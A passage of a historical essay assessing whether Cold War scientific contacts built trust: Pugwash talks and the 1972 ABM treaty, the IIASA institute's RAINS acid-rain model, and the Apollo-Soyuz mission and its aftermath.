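Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. It expects 300 to survive a surprise attack, and it thinks that landing 200 warheads in reply would be enough to deter the attacker. If its rival then builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads, the state can count on landing only 150. It could build another 167 missiles to bring that number back up to 200, or it could put three warheads on each missile it already has, so that 750 would land. But with the second option the state would own 3,000 warheads, and the rival would have much more reason to fear a surprise attack. The rival might respond with more missiles or a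 bigger defence.

The numbers are invented, but the United States did react to ABMs. The American scientist George Rathjens told the Moscow meeting in 1967 that his country was developing missiles with multiple warheads in response, and was perhaps overreacting.

A defence can provoke this response even if it works badly, because cautious planners assume it might work well. In May 1966 a White House official wrote that very few missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm the system around Moscow. Even so, American bomber and missile commanders planned massive nuclear strikes on Soviet anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

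Defences also make deep cuts in missiles harder. If the state in the example had only 200 missiles and lost 140 in a surprise attack, a defence that could stop 150 warheads would stop all 60 that were left. Wiesner thought ABMs would be extremely unsettling if each side had only a small deterrent.

Soviet officials in the mid-1960s had a different view, which Nazarkin (2021) sums up as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral." Millionshchikov said that memories of destruction in the Second World War were too vivid for the Soviet public to accept a ban on defences alone. The United States also had more long-range missiles and bombers, so such a ban would have left the Soviet Union facing a larger force with no defence against it.

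### From Udaipur to Moscow

At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues for banning missile defences. One of them was Jack Ruina, an engineer who later joined Doty's trip to Moscow. In *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and another senior Soviet scientist, Lev Artsimovich, heard this argument from Americans that year and later helped to persuade their government.

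But the argument also reached Moscow through official channels. On 16 January 1964, Foster had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, which Nazarkin quotes, Foster proposed that both countries give up large missile defences and said such a system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Soviet leaders could therefore have learned of the idea from their own ambassador at about the time Soviet scientists were hearing it in India.

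They did not act on it for years. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected the idea, insisting that defensive weapons were not the problem.

The American record of the Moscow meeting six months later, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, is the best evidence of what the scientists had achieved by then. In it, Millionshchikov recalls Ruina's 1964 proposal and says the Soviet side had opposed it and had not even thought it worth analysing. If he helped persuade his government, he probably did so mostly after December 1967.

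By the time of this meeting, however, Millionshchikov was ready to discuss limits. He presented an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and keeping them "thin". When Wiesner asked if he really meant this, he said yes. His delegation was under close official supervision, so the government had probably softened its position somewhat before the Americans arrived.

The Americans had changed their position too. They had previously wanted to ban defences and deal with offensive missiles separately, but now they agreed to discuss both together, as the Soviets had always demanded. The historian Vladimir Khvostov called this very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Shchukin also found it hopeful. He still defended missile defence as perfectly moral, though, and used the word "cobweb" for a system too thin to affect the nuclear balance. The clearest change of mind in the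 record is therefore American, but it matched official policy, because Washington had already offered to negotiate on both kinds of weapon.

Wiesner had brought a paper setting out four options for the two governments: do nothing, ban defences and freeze offensive missiles, ban defences and cut offensive missiles, or limit both. Khvostov preferred the last, and in 1972 the two governments chose it. In Moscow, though, the two sides drew up a list of questions instead of trying to negotiate numbers. The first question was whether they could find mutually acceptable limits on missile defences.

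The mood was good, but it settled little. The participants spent most of the second day arguing about the Vietnam War. On the third day another Soviet scientist, Anatoly Blagonravov, said that the main obstacle to arms control was a lack of full trust. Millionshchikov later argued that reductions depended mainly on confidence. Wiesner replied that trust was important but that basing military security on trust alone would be unrealistic, and that they should ask how an agreement might work without it. Aleksandr Vinogradov, a Soviet geochemist, said that "in this room at any rate there was trust on both sides", but complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

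Pugwash had claimed more in its newsletter, which said there was little doubt that discussions at its conferences had inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations in 1962 (Pugwash, 1964). Under the proposal, each superpower would keep a small deterrent while the world moved towards disarmament. Wiesner told the Moscow meeting that he had once favoured such a deterrent of 100 to 200 missiles. He may have influenced the Soviet proposal, but Vinogradov was right that nobody had carried it out.

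Millionshchikov would not promise to take the Americans' questions to his leaders. He said that if he recommended the subject to one of them, he would have to face questions "as if he were a student", and that he did not yet know the answers. The remark suggests that he could reach the leadership but was reluctant to raise the subject until he had studied it.

In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive weapons. The talks began in November 1969, and Soviet negotiators soon proposed extensive limits on missile defence. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one to protect its capital and one a missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each site.

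### What changed the Soviet position?

*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) makes the most thorough case that the scientists influenced policy. Its argument depends on how the Soviet state worked. Very few people made security policy, so foreign ideas had few ways in. But if scientists with access to the top leaders persuaded them, the leaders could change policy quickly, without having to win over a parliament or an independent press. In the United States, ideas reached the government more easily, but their supporters then had to build a coalition to turn them into policy.

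Soviet scientists had influence only when a leader was willing to listen, which explains why the same scientists might succeed in one year and fail in another. This also makes the theory harder to test, because differences in access could explain both a change in policy and the lack of one. Independent evidence of who advised whom is therefore essential. Evangelista later acknowledged in an ISSF review forum that newer research gives a much richer account of Soviet Pugwash than he had been able to.

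Another possible explanation is cost, which gave the Soviet government a constant reason to want limits on missile defences but doesn't explain why it accepted limits when it did. According to the *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), American officials told their allies in March 1967 that the Soviets knew from experience how expensive these defences were. Kosygin must have known this too when he rejected limits three months later.

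Technical failure explains somewhat more. In the same briefing, American officials said the Soviet programme had progressed so irregularly that it might have made a false start and run into difficulties. According to Unredacted, the Moscow system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles. Soviet engineers did not need to learn this from foreigners. But technical failure would be a reason to stop work on a defence, which a government can do without a treaty.

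American bargaining pressure can explain why the Soviets wanted a treaty. McNamara announced in September 1967 that the United States would build a limited missile defence. Gromyko made his announcement in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund it. Even if the Soviet government still thought missile defence was moral, it could have wanted a treaty to stop the Americans from building a better system than theirs. The treaty also let the Soviets keep their Moscow system. The White House's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) predicted that critics would complain that this gave the Soviets some protection against China, Britain and France, while the Americans were left with a defence of Washington that nobody wanted.

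Pressure and persuasion could have worked together. An American missile defence was a threat to Moscow, but the Soviet government could have responded by building more missiles, trying to catch up in missile defence or negotiating. Soviet scientists who understood the American argument could explain why the first two choices would keep the arms race going. The weakness of this account is that Soviet diplomats and Kosygin himself had heard the same argument. In Adler's history, official negotiators carried American arms control theory to Moscow, which didn't require scientific exchange.

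American conduct is also poor evidence of Pugwash's influence. In June 1972 Kissinger, by then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive. He had heard this argument in Moscow in 1967, but he had also taken part in a long American debate about it. Nixon's officials valued the treaty mainly as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat.

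On the first of the four tests, Soviet scientists did become more interested in limiting missile defence between 1964 and the end of 1967, though a change in the American position removed their main objection. The result on the second test is stronger, because senior Soviet officials heard the argument directly in December 1967 and Millionshchikov could have taken it further. Soviet policy certainly changed, since Soviet negotiators proposed limits of a kind that Kosygin had rejected. But the evidence does not include a Soviet document from 1968 or 1969 showing that a leader changed his mind because of something a scientist had told him.

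The fourth test is the hardest to meet. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of track two diplomacy, says that the discussions may have been necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits and to want an agreement so much. But it casts doubt on whether the treaty depended on them, because bargaining might have led to it anyway. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998) took a similar middle position after studying sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before. He concluded that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but that the sources also show its limits.

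The scientists probably made the 1972 treaty somewhat easier to reach by familiarising Soviet experts with an argument that had at first offended their government. They may have made the treaty happen sooner or tightened its limits. The two governments would probably have signed a treaty without them, since both had strong reasons to avoid an expensive race to build defences that did not work.

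## What did a joint East-West research institute achieve?

At the Pugwash conferences, scientists from East and West spent a few days at a time discussing nuclear weapons. At the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), outside Vienna, they worked together for months or years on civilian problems such as energy and pollution. The institute's computer model of acid rain, called RAINS, helped European governments negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. It is much harder to show that the institute made the superpowers trust each other, and its work had very little to do with their weapons.

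### An institute without governments

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers suggested an East-West institute as part of "bridge-building", a policy of peaceful contact intended to soften Soviet rule or make its eventual collapse safer. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore the idea. Bundy negotiated with Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official and the son-in-law of Premier Alexei Kosygin. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives the fullest account of their talks. McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents, so the account is well informed but probably sympathetic.

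Bundy toured European capitals in 1967, then wrote a report that made the case for research in systems analysis without mentioning East-West bridge-building. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large, complicated undertakings, such as a hospital system or a city's transport. The Americans led the field, and the Soviets wanted to learn from them. McDonald doubts that anyone would have founded the institute for the research alone or for better relations alone.

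A dispute over East Germany's status nearly stopped the project. The Soviet government wanted to raise East Germany's international standing, and West Germany opposed giving it an equal place in international bodies. Partly because of this, the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting in England in June 1968. The founders avoided the problem by making scientific organisations the members, so an East German academy could join without any Western government recognising East Germany. But governments still provided most of the money, and the negotiators had official authority to make a deal.

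The talks survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and a change of American president. According to IIASA's *Founding of institute*, Bundy and Henry Kissinger thought that having a Democrat as its representative would embarrass Richard Nixon's Republican administration, so Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, took over from Bundy.

Organisations from twelve countries founded the institute in October 1972. The American and Soviet members would each pay a third of the budget. An American would be director, a Soviet official would chair the council, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. The founders had agreed very early to avoid military strategy. The council was even more cautious in practice. In 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on topics such as the economics of deep-sea mining because governments were negotiating the law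 of the sea at the time.

### How the acid rain model worked

Sulphur from power stations and factories can drift across borders and fall as acid rain, which kills fish and damages forests. In 1979, 33 countries signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders, and in 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30%. A tonne of sulphur does more damage in some places than in others, so an equal cut for every country may be less fair than it sounds.

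Researchers at the institute began work on RAINS in 1983. They estimated sulphur emissions from the energy use of 27 European countries between 1960 and 2030, as Rindzevičiūtė (2016) explains in *The Power of Systems*, a history of the institute. They then had to work out where the sulphur went. Modellers do this with a source-receptor matrix, a table of how much of each country's pollution lands in each area. Adding up every country's contribution to an area gives the total deposition there.

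The modellers could compare that total with the area's critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term. Finally, they could estimate what different combinations of national cuts would cost.

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and a forest receives 4% of A's emissions and 1% of B's. The forest gets 5,000 tonnes a year, but its critical load is 3,500. If both countries cut their emissions by 30%, they remove 60,000 tonnes between them, and deposition falls to 3,500 tonnes. Country A could achieve the same result alone by removing 37,500 tonnes. Cutting only A's emissions is the cheapest solution unless removing a tonne costs more than four times as much in A as in B.

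The numbers are invented, but RAINS could do this kind of calculation for all of Europe at once, searching for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet chosen limits on deposition. Negotiators used this "optimization mode" extensively for the 1994 sulphur protocol, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. Schöpp and colleagues, who worked on the model, wrote that RAINS and similar models had revealed the weakness of flat-rate cuts.

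Much of this evidence comes from the institute, which has an interest in the model's reputation. But the protocol itself supports the claim, because its negotiators based national targets on critical loads instead of the equal percentages used in 1985. It is therefore easy to trace how an idea from the institute reached officials and changed what they agreed.

RAINS probably mainly affected how governments divided the cuts. They would probably have agreed to further cuts without it. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they took their first step in 1985 without an integrated model. By 1991 analysts also expected economic restructuring in Eastern Europe to lower sulphur emissions considerably.

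### Why both blocs accepted it

Both blocs helped build the model. Eliodoro Runca, the Italian scientist who started the project, travelled to Moscow, Helsinki and Stockholm in 1983 to win support, and Polish and East German institutes joined the following year. The modellers took pollution data from the convention's two official centres, in Oslo and Moscow. This let Soviet officials control which data left their country, where much environmental data was secret, partly for military reasons.

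The modellers also promised not to recommend policies, a restraint that international scientific reports on AI have adopted too. Officials did not have to take the institute's word for the results, because they could run the model themselves, choosing a country's energy plans and pollution controls and seeing the consequences. The institute eventually gave out some 900 copies of the model in more than 50 countries, according to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*.

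It also helped that the dispute over acid rain didn't divide East from West. In 1978, five years before the institute began work on RAINS, the Soviet Union and Norway agreed to promote a treaty on acid rain. The main opposition came from Britain, France and West Germany. The RAINS model covered only European emissions, so it didn't require the United States and the Soviet Union to settle anything between themselves.

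The political scientist Robert Darst argued that the Soviet government joined the convention for foreign policy reasons and learned nothing that changed its domestic environmental policies. Rindzevičiūtė replies that Darst ignored RAINS and the lower-level Soviet officials and scientists who took part. This reply gives good reason to think that Soviet environmental science benefited, but it is weaker evidence that Soviet factories polluted less as a result.

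The Soviet Union had broken up by the time of the 1994 protocol, so the protocol cannot show that Cold War rivals would have accepted limits based on a shared model. But their scientists did start building the model during the hostility of the early 1980s.

### Spies, money and energy forecasts

Howard Raiffa, the institute's American first director, suspected that some of his staff worked for intelligence agencies, but he tolerated it. The institute did no secret research, and he never locked his office. According to McDonald, the suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own countrymen. But in 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home.

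President Ronald Reagan's administration was by then trying to isolate the Soviet Union. In 1981 the US National Science Foundation, facing a large cut to its international budget, stopped funding the institute. It cited other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for a year, but the administration cut it again and added national security to its reasons. The National Academy of Sciences examined the classified evidence and still wanted to stay. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, refused, citing "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and martial law in Poland. McDonald reports that people who knew the classified evidence kept disagreeing about it. Some thought it fully justified the withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

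Because the members were not governments, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could keep the United States in by taking over its membership in 1983. The Academy raised $1.15 million, 57% of the American share. Britain's Royal Society left. Soviet leaders also decided to withdraw, but changed their minds after Gvishiani organised a lobbying campaign that won over Yuri Andropov, who would soon lead the Soviet Union.

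The institute's survival is evidence that joint research can outlast the political thaw that produced it. But the cooperation did not stop relations from worsening, and the White House did not support the institute again until the end of 1989, when the Cold War was ending. American policy towards the Soviet Union seems to have affected the institute far more than the institute affected American policy.

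Some of the research also received serious criticism. In 1984 Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne, who had both worked at the institute, argued in the journal *Nature* that its global energy projections rested on informal guesswork and that small changes in the assumptions could greatly alter the results. Michael Thompson, an anthropologist, drew on his time at the institute for an essay called "Among the Energy Tribes", according to Dayé (2018). International teams can share the same errors, so their agreement on a forecast does not prove that it is reliable.

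### Did the institute change Soviet thinking?

Rindzevičiūtė makes the most ambitious claim for the institute, arguing that Soviet experts who worked on global models began to think differently about how to govern, and that their ideas helped to change the Soviet system from within. Soviet planners had traditionally thought of government as control, in which leaders set a goal, gave orders and corrected any deviations. Global models made this look unrealistic, because the economy, technology and nature affected each other in ways nobody could fully predict. In later work, Rindzevičiūtė described systems analysis as an important intellectual resource for the regime's "endogenous liberalization".

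At a 1983 conference at the institute, Soviet scholars began to discuss publicly the theories of Nikolai Kondratiev, an economist whose work Stalin had condemned in the 1930s. This suggests they had more freedom there than at home, though they may have held the same opinions before they arrived.

The Soviet mathematician Nikita Moiseev is a more important case. He contrasted control with guidance, which he compared to digging irrigation channels for human energy. In 1984 he published an article with Ivan Frolov, a leading Communist Party philosopher, on how humanity and the natural world interact. The party's new draft programme then included "global problems" for the first time. In 1986 Vadim Zagladin, another party philosopher, wrote that the draft reflected the conclusions of scientists who had studied the effects of nuclear war. This is unusually good evidence that scientists' ideas reached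 the Soviet leadership.

But the institute contributed less to these ideas than one might expect. Moiseev's colleagues did their nuclear war research in Moscow, and he failed to persuade the institute to join him in modelling the natural world. His views were based on a theory from the earlier Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky, which Moiseev had promoted since the late 1960s, several years before the institute opened. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 also gave reformers a much more receptive leader.

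Another difficulty is that any difference between the institute's Soviet researchers and their colleagues at home may have existed before they joined. The institute appealed to people already interested in the outside world, and at first the Soviet side gave Raiffa a list of candidates to choose from.

Dayé, who reviewed the book, found its argument "very plausible" but not fully explored. Participants came to understand each other better, although some Westerners who saw the Soviet system in action decided it was even worse than they had thought. McDonald, however, found little evidence that this understanding systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Rindzevičiūtė is probably right that the institute helped spread new ways of thinking among Soviet experts, but there is not enough evidence to say it caused political change.

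### Did any of this affect weapons?

The closest connection was nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the planet. In 1983 Moiseev's colleagues simulated the full year after a 5,742-megaton war and found that temperatures would fall by 15–40°C across a region from Chad to Siberia. Soviet and American scientists compared results that October over a live television link between Moscow and Washington.

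Robock, Xia and colleagues, who study nuclear winter themselves, say the theory helped to end the nuclear arms race. Its implications were less obvious at the time, and Moiseev first argued that it strengthened the case for deterrence, and only later that it was a reason to disarm. In his memoirs he recalled a military strategist complaining that the modellers had made his work obsolete, but one remark is not evidence that Soviet war plans changed.

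Nuclear winter research was not an IIASA project, though some of the same people were involved in both. For example, the chair of the American panel in the television discussion sat on the US committee for the institute. In the 1980s, IIASA researchers studied how moving money from military budgets to farming might affect the world's food supply. That work dealt with military spending and gave neither side a way to limit or inspect weapons. The founders kept the institute out of military strategy, which made it acceptable to both governments but left it little chance to make dangerous military technology safer.

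### Membership today

The institute had 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They included bodies from the United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Membership contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, when they made up about 27% of the institute's income.

The National Science Foundation, which dropped the institute in the 1980s, now pays the American dues. It has also replaced the National Academy of Sciences as the American member, according to IIASA's *United States of America*. The Russian Academy of Sciences is still a member, although ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended it over the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian academies' shared membership in the institute did not prevent the full-scale invasion in 2022. China's member, the National Natural Science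 Foundation, decided to double its contribution from 2026.

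## Did the Apollo-Soyuz mission build trust that lasted?

Millions watched on television in July 1975 as an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The Apollo-Soyuz mission created good working relations among the engineers and crews, and it produced a docking design that Americans and Russians used together twenty years later. But American opinion of the Soviet Union got worse after the flight, and the two governments soon gave up their plans for a second joint flight.

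### From rescue plan to joint flight

NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a space agreement in 1962, but the results were disappointing. In May 1970, the year after Americans first walked on the Moon, the Soviets accepted an American proposal for a common docking mechanism that would let each country rescue the other's crews. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress, gives two possible reasons for the change. After repeated trouble docking their own spacecraft, Soviet engineers may have wanted to learn from the Americans. Soviet leaders may also have thought that a joint venture would improve their image. The Soviets themselves credited better relations between the two countries.

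The engineers did not start the project. Glynn Lunney, who became its American technical director, told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1999) that NASA had called him "kind of out of the blue" and asked him to prepare for talks in Moscow. He had not known about the earlier contacts between the head of NASA and the Soviet Academy.

In January 1971 the talks turned from future spacecraft to a test flight with existing ones. President Richard Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin approved the flight in a space agreement they signed in Moscow on 24 May 1972. It was one of 11 agreements on scientific and technical cooperation the two governments signed between 1972 and 1974, so détente was well under way before the engineers had built anything for the flight.

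### What the engineers had to solve

Earlier, one spacecraft usually carried a probe and the other a socket, so two with the same part could not dock. The new mechanism had matching parts on both sides, and either craft could take the active role. The active craft pushed out a ring with guides, which lined up with the other craft's ring and latched onto it. The ring then retracted, pulling the craft together, and hooks closed to make an airtight joint. Each country built its own version, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project*, a fact sheet from the time.

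The crews also breathed different air. Soyuz normally carried a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen at sea-level pressure, about 760 millimetres of mercury. Apollo used pure oxygen at roughly a third of that pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight into Apollo could have got the bends, as a diver can by surfacing too fast. The Americans therefore built a docking module as an airlock between the two cabins. The Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz so that the crews could pass through the module more quickly. On a rehearsal flight in December 1974, the crew of Soyuz 16 lowered the pressure to 510 millimetres, about two-thirds of normal.

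Agreeing on flight rules was harder in some ways, because the two countries had different ideas about how to fly. If an instrument failed, Apollo astronauts switched to a backup and tried to continue, while cosmonauts landed as soon as possible. Apollo also relied much more on its pilots, whereas ground controllers could steer Soyuz automatically. Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's space centre in Houston, thought communication was a bigger problem than technology, and he didn't mean only the language. He wrote this in his foreword to *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), the official history written under contract to NASA.

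Joint working groups settled these differences at long meetings in Houston and Moscow. According to Ezell and Ezell, the chairman of one group complained in his notes that "translations cannot be trusted" and that Russian took twice as long to say as English. In 1973 Lunney worried that the Soviets kept missing deadlines, so NASA arranged a formal review halfway through the project.

### What the Soviets disclosed

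Soviet officials feared that opening their space programme to foreigners would reveal military secrets, and their news media rarely admitted failures they could hide, according to The Space Review. But the Americans would not put astronauts aboard Soyuz without knowing what had gone wrong on earlier flights.

The worst accident was recent, in June 1971, when three cosmonauts died returning to Earth in Soyuz 11. A valve had let the air out of their cabin, and they were not wearing pressure suits. Time's *Triumph and Tragedy of Soyuz 11* reported that Soviet officials displayed the bodies in Moscow a day later and had evidently worked out the cause, but did not announce it. At NASA's centre in Houston, the astronauts' doctor suspected a toxic substance, while the director suspected a loss of pressure.

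For two years, the Soviets gave their American partners conflicting explanations of the Soyuz 11 deaths. A Soviet specialist hinted privately in December 1971 that a valve was to blame, but a senior cosmonaut told American reporters in June 1973 that the hatch seals had failed. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, finally explained the accident, which Ezell and Ezell say ended the speculation. The Soviets gave this fairly detailed account only after working with the Americans for some time, and it concerned a fault that could have killed Americans.

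Bushuyev was quicker to discuss Soyuz 15, which failed to dock with a Soviet space station in August 1974. He talked to Lunney about it the day after the launch and said the crew had been testing an automatic system that the joint flight would not use. NASA accepted this explanation, though it came from officials with a strong interest in continuing the project. Before Soyuz 16, the Soviets offered to tell NASA the launch date five days in advance if it kept the date from the press. NASA refused, so it learned of the launch by telephone after liftoff. After the flight, Soviet officials let reporters question the crew at Star City, the cosmonauts' training centre, which most of the reporters had never been allowed to visit.

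The American crew inspected the Soviet spacecraft and its launch site before the joint flight. No foreign crew had seen a Soviet spacecraft before launch, according to People's World, an American left-wing newspaper. But the Soviets withheld a lot. They did not reveal that Bushuyev was one of their most senior designers and had worked on missiles as well as spacecraft since 1946. They also politely refused to help with NASA's history of the project.

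These disclosures broke with the Soviet habit of secrecy and carried some risk, so they are better evidence of cooperation than the handshake. NASA had good reason to trust what it learned about Soyuz, but an explanation of a faulty valve revealed little about Soviet intentions towards the United States.

### Complaints about the mission

The flight cost NASA $214.2 million, plus an Apollo spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million left over from earlier plans. The Soviets did not publish their costs. Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, called the decision to fly "foolish and feckless" and thought NASA should have spent the money on another mission to its Skylab space station. NASA planners had rejected a second Skylab in 1971 as too expensive.

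Senator William Proxmire attacked the mission as unsafe. On 2 July 1975 he released testimony from a CIA official who doubted that the Soviets could manage two space missions at once, since two cosmonauts would still be aboard the space station Salyut 4. Bushuyev had promised that the missions would have separate control centres and that the joint flight would have priority. NASA relied on this promise but also on its own specialists, who calculated that the two missions would need the same Soviet ground station only twice, once for about half a minute and once for about a minute and a half. NASA refused to postpone the launch.

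Proxmire also said that some American technology had reached the Soviet Union through the project, and that the Soviets had benefited most from watching how NASA managed its programmes. Ezell and Ezell record that he drew on CIA information for these claims. Kraft agreed that management was the main thing the Soviets could have learned, but doubted that they could apply it. The Americans had lent them an Apollo radio, but NASA was already replacing that model, and the Soviets lacked the factories to make its parts. In 1980 the Congressional Research Service found no evidence of harm from any transfer of technology. Some experts still thought that the Soviets had gained useful knowledge of command and control.

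The complaint about propaganda had more support. American reports described Soyuz as primitive, but Soviet newspapers reported that American specialists had praised its "high technical qualities" and implied that the Soviet Union led in space flight. Critics said that the United States had paid for its rival to look like an equal. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a larger and more visible joint project would increase both this risk and the benefit of showing the world that rivals could cooperate.

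### Did Americans think better of the Soviet Union?

The best American evidence comes from surveys that asked similar questions before and after the flight. Smith, in *The Polls*, collected their results:

| | Before the flight | After the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of Russia | 18.7% (March 1975) | 12.4% (March 1977) |
| Unfavourable view of Russia | 36.1% (March 1975) | 47.5% (March 1977) |
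| Long-term agreements with Russia to keep the peace are possible | 59.1% (December 1974) | 44.9% (December 1975) |

The National Opinion Research Center conducted both surveys of favourable and unfavourable views. In June 1976, between the two, a Gallup poll with slightly different wording found that only 8% of Americans had a favourable view of Russia and 58.1% an unfavourable one. The wording of the question about agreements also changed a little, but probably not enough to explain a fall of 14 percentage points.

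The flight doesn't even seem to have made Americans keener on joint flights. In February 1972, 66.5% favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union on exploring space. In December 1975, five months after the docking, 46% favoured more joint missions and 33.8% opposed them. The questions differed, since someone could support cooperation in general but think one expensive flight was enough. Still, there was no great public demand for a second flight.

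The flight could still have affected American opinion of Russia, which might have fallen further without it or improved for a few weeks between surveys. Soviet and Cuban involvement in Angola's civil war was also turning Americans against détente during the winter after the flight. But Russia had been most popular in July 1973, two years before the docking, when 19.3% of Americans had a favourable view and 29.7% an unfavourable one. Opinion seems to have followed the general state of relations more than events in space.

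According to a much more positive account published by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, the mission significantly improved each country's image in the other, even if the friendship was short-lived. The American polls don't support this. The mission may have improved America's image among the Soviet public, which took great pride in space flight, but independent pollsters could not work freely in the Soviet Union, so there is no comparable way to check.

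### What the engineers learned about each other

The mission had a much clearer effect on the people who worked on it. Most of the Americans had joined NASA during the Cold War to help beat the Soviets in space, and not all of them liked the idea of helping their rivals. Kraft admitted having concerns at the start, but by April 1976 he wanted NASA to "continue rubbing elbows with the Russians". Thomas Stafford, who commanded the American crew, said good faith had been essential to something so technically difficult.

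These are participants' opinions, and NASA paid for the history that recorded them. But the authors sat in on meetings and read the project's correspondence, so they didn't depend entirely on interviews after a successful flight. They had much less evidence from the Soviet side, because Soviet officials gave them few chances to speak to Soviet staff.

The engineers had practical reasons to trust each other. They tested parts together, exchanged safety reports and had to be ready by an agreed date. Ezell and Ezell argue that this deadline made it difficult for either government to stall for political reasons, the way governments could in arms talks. An engineer who promised a working latch soon had to produce it, so that promise was much easier to check than one about missiles several years later.

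Only about 100 Americans and at most 200 Soviets dealt with each other directly, and they did not make foreign policy. Kraft expected worsening relations to affect talks about space and called this "unfortunate, but a fact of life".

### The joint flights that never happened

NASA wanted the mission to lead to regular cooperation. From October 1973 the Americans repeatedly asked about later flights, but the Soviets told them to wait. Bushuyev said he did not have enough people to prepare for one flight while planning the next. When he made his last visit to Houston in November 1975, the two sides still had not agreed on a follow-up project.

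Prospects for cooperation improved for a while in May 1977, when the two governments renewed their space agreement for five years. NASA and the Soviet Academy set up groups to plan a docking between the new American space shuttle and a Soviet Salyut station, perhaps in 1981. This project was more useful than repeating Apollo-Soyuz, since the shuttle could carry heavy supplies and Salyut could stay in orbit for much longer. The two organizations also agreed to consider an international space platform.

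By 1978 the White House had doubts about being seen in another spectacular mission with the Soviets, partly because of their treatment of dissidents. The shuttle plan lapsed, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made relations much worse. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan's administration let the space agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland, which it also cited when it refused to stay in the Vienna institute.

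Military competition in space continued during the cooperation. Around the time of the joint flight, the Soviets began a second phase of anti-satellite weapons tests, and both countries expanded their military space programmes. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1985 that good relations usually led to space cooperation, but that there was little evidence that cooperation improved relations. It added that experts disagreed on whether relations would have been worse without the cooperation.

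Some less visible projects survived. A Soviet satellite carried American medical instruments in 1983, and the two Soviet probes sent to Venus and Halley's Comet in the mid-1980s carried three American-built experiments. The Soviet press either ignored or denied the American role in the comet mission. These projects were useless as showcases, but neither government had to defend them to a large audience when relations were bad. France also continued its space work with the Soviets. It decided that the scientific results and open lines of communication were worth more than a symbolic protest, and the American government could have made the same choice.

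### Shuttle-Mir and the space station

An American shuttle finally docked with the Russian space station Mir in June 1995. It used a later version of the 1975 docking mechanism. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who had led the Soviet work on the original, had developed this version for the Soviet Union's own shuttle, which never flew to Mir. American shuttles used another version to dock with the International Space Station until their last flight in 2011. In the 1990s, Stafford headed a task force that advised NASA on the Mir dockings.

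This is good evidence that the 1975 flight left useful skills behind. People who had worked on it knew that the two countries could build compatible equipment, and they had already solved some of the problems in doing so. But the Soviets kept developing the docking mechanism for their own purposes, and American and Russian engineers could probably have designed another. The flight may have made the later missions quicker to arrange or safer.

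Apollo-Soyuz did much less to make the later joint missions politically possible. The Soviet Union broke up during the twenty years between the two dockings. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) credited the new political relationship for joint projects that "would have been unimaginable just a few years ago". If the 1975 flight had created lasting trust between the governments, they would probably have gone ahead with the shuttle and Salyut mission they had started planning in 1977.

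The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) takes a more favourable view, describing space as one of the few areas of collaboration that survived the Cold War. Scientific contacts survived, but joint human space flight stopped for most of two decades. The International Space Station has lasted better, and the two countries kept running it together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They depend on each other to operate it, so leaving would be expensive for both. The station is stronger evidence that shared equipment can keep countries working together than that those countries trust each other, and it did not prevent the invasion.

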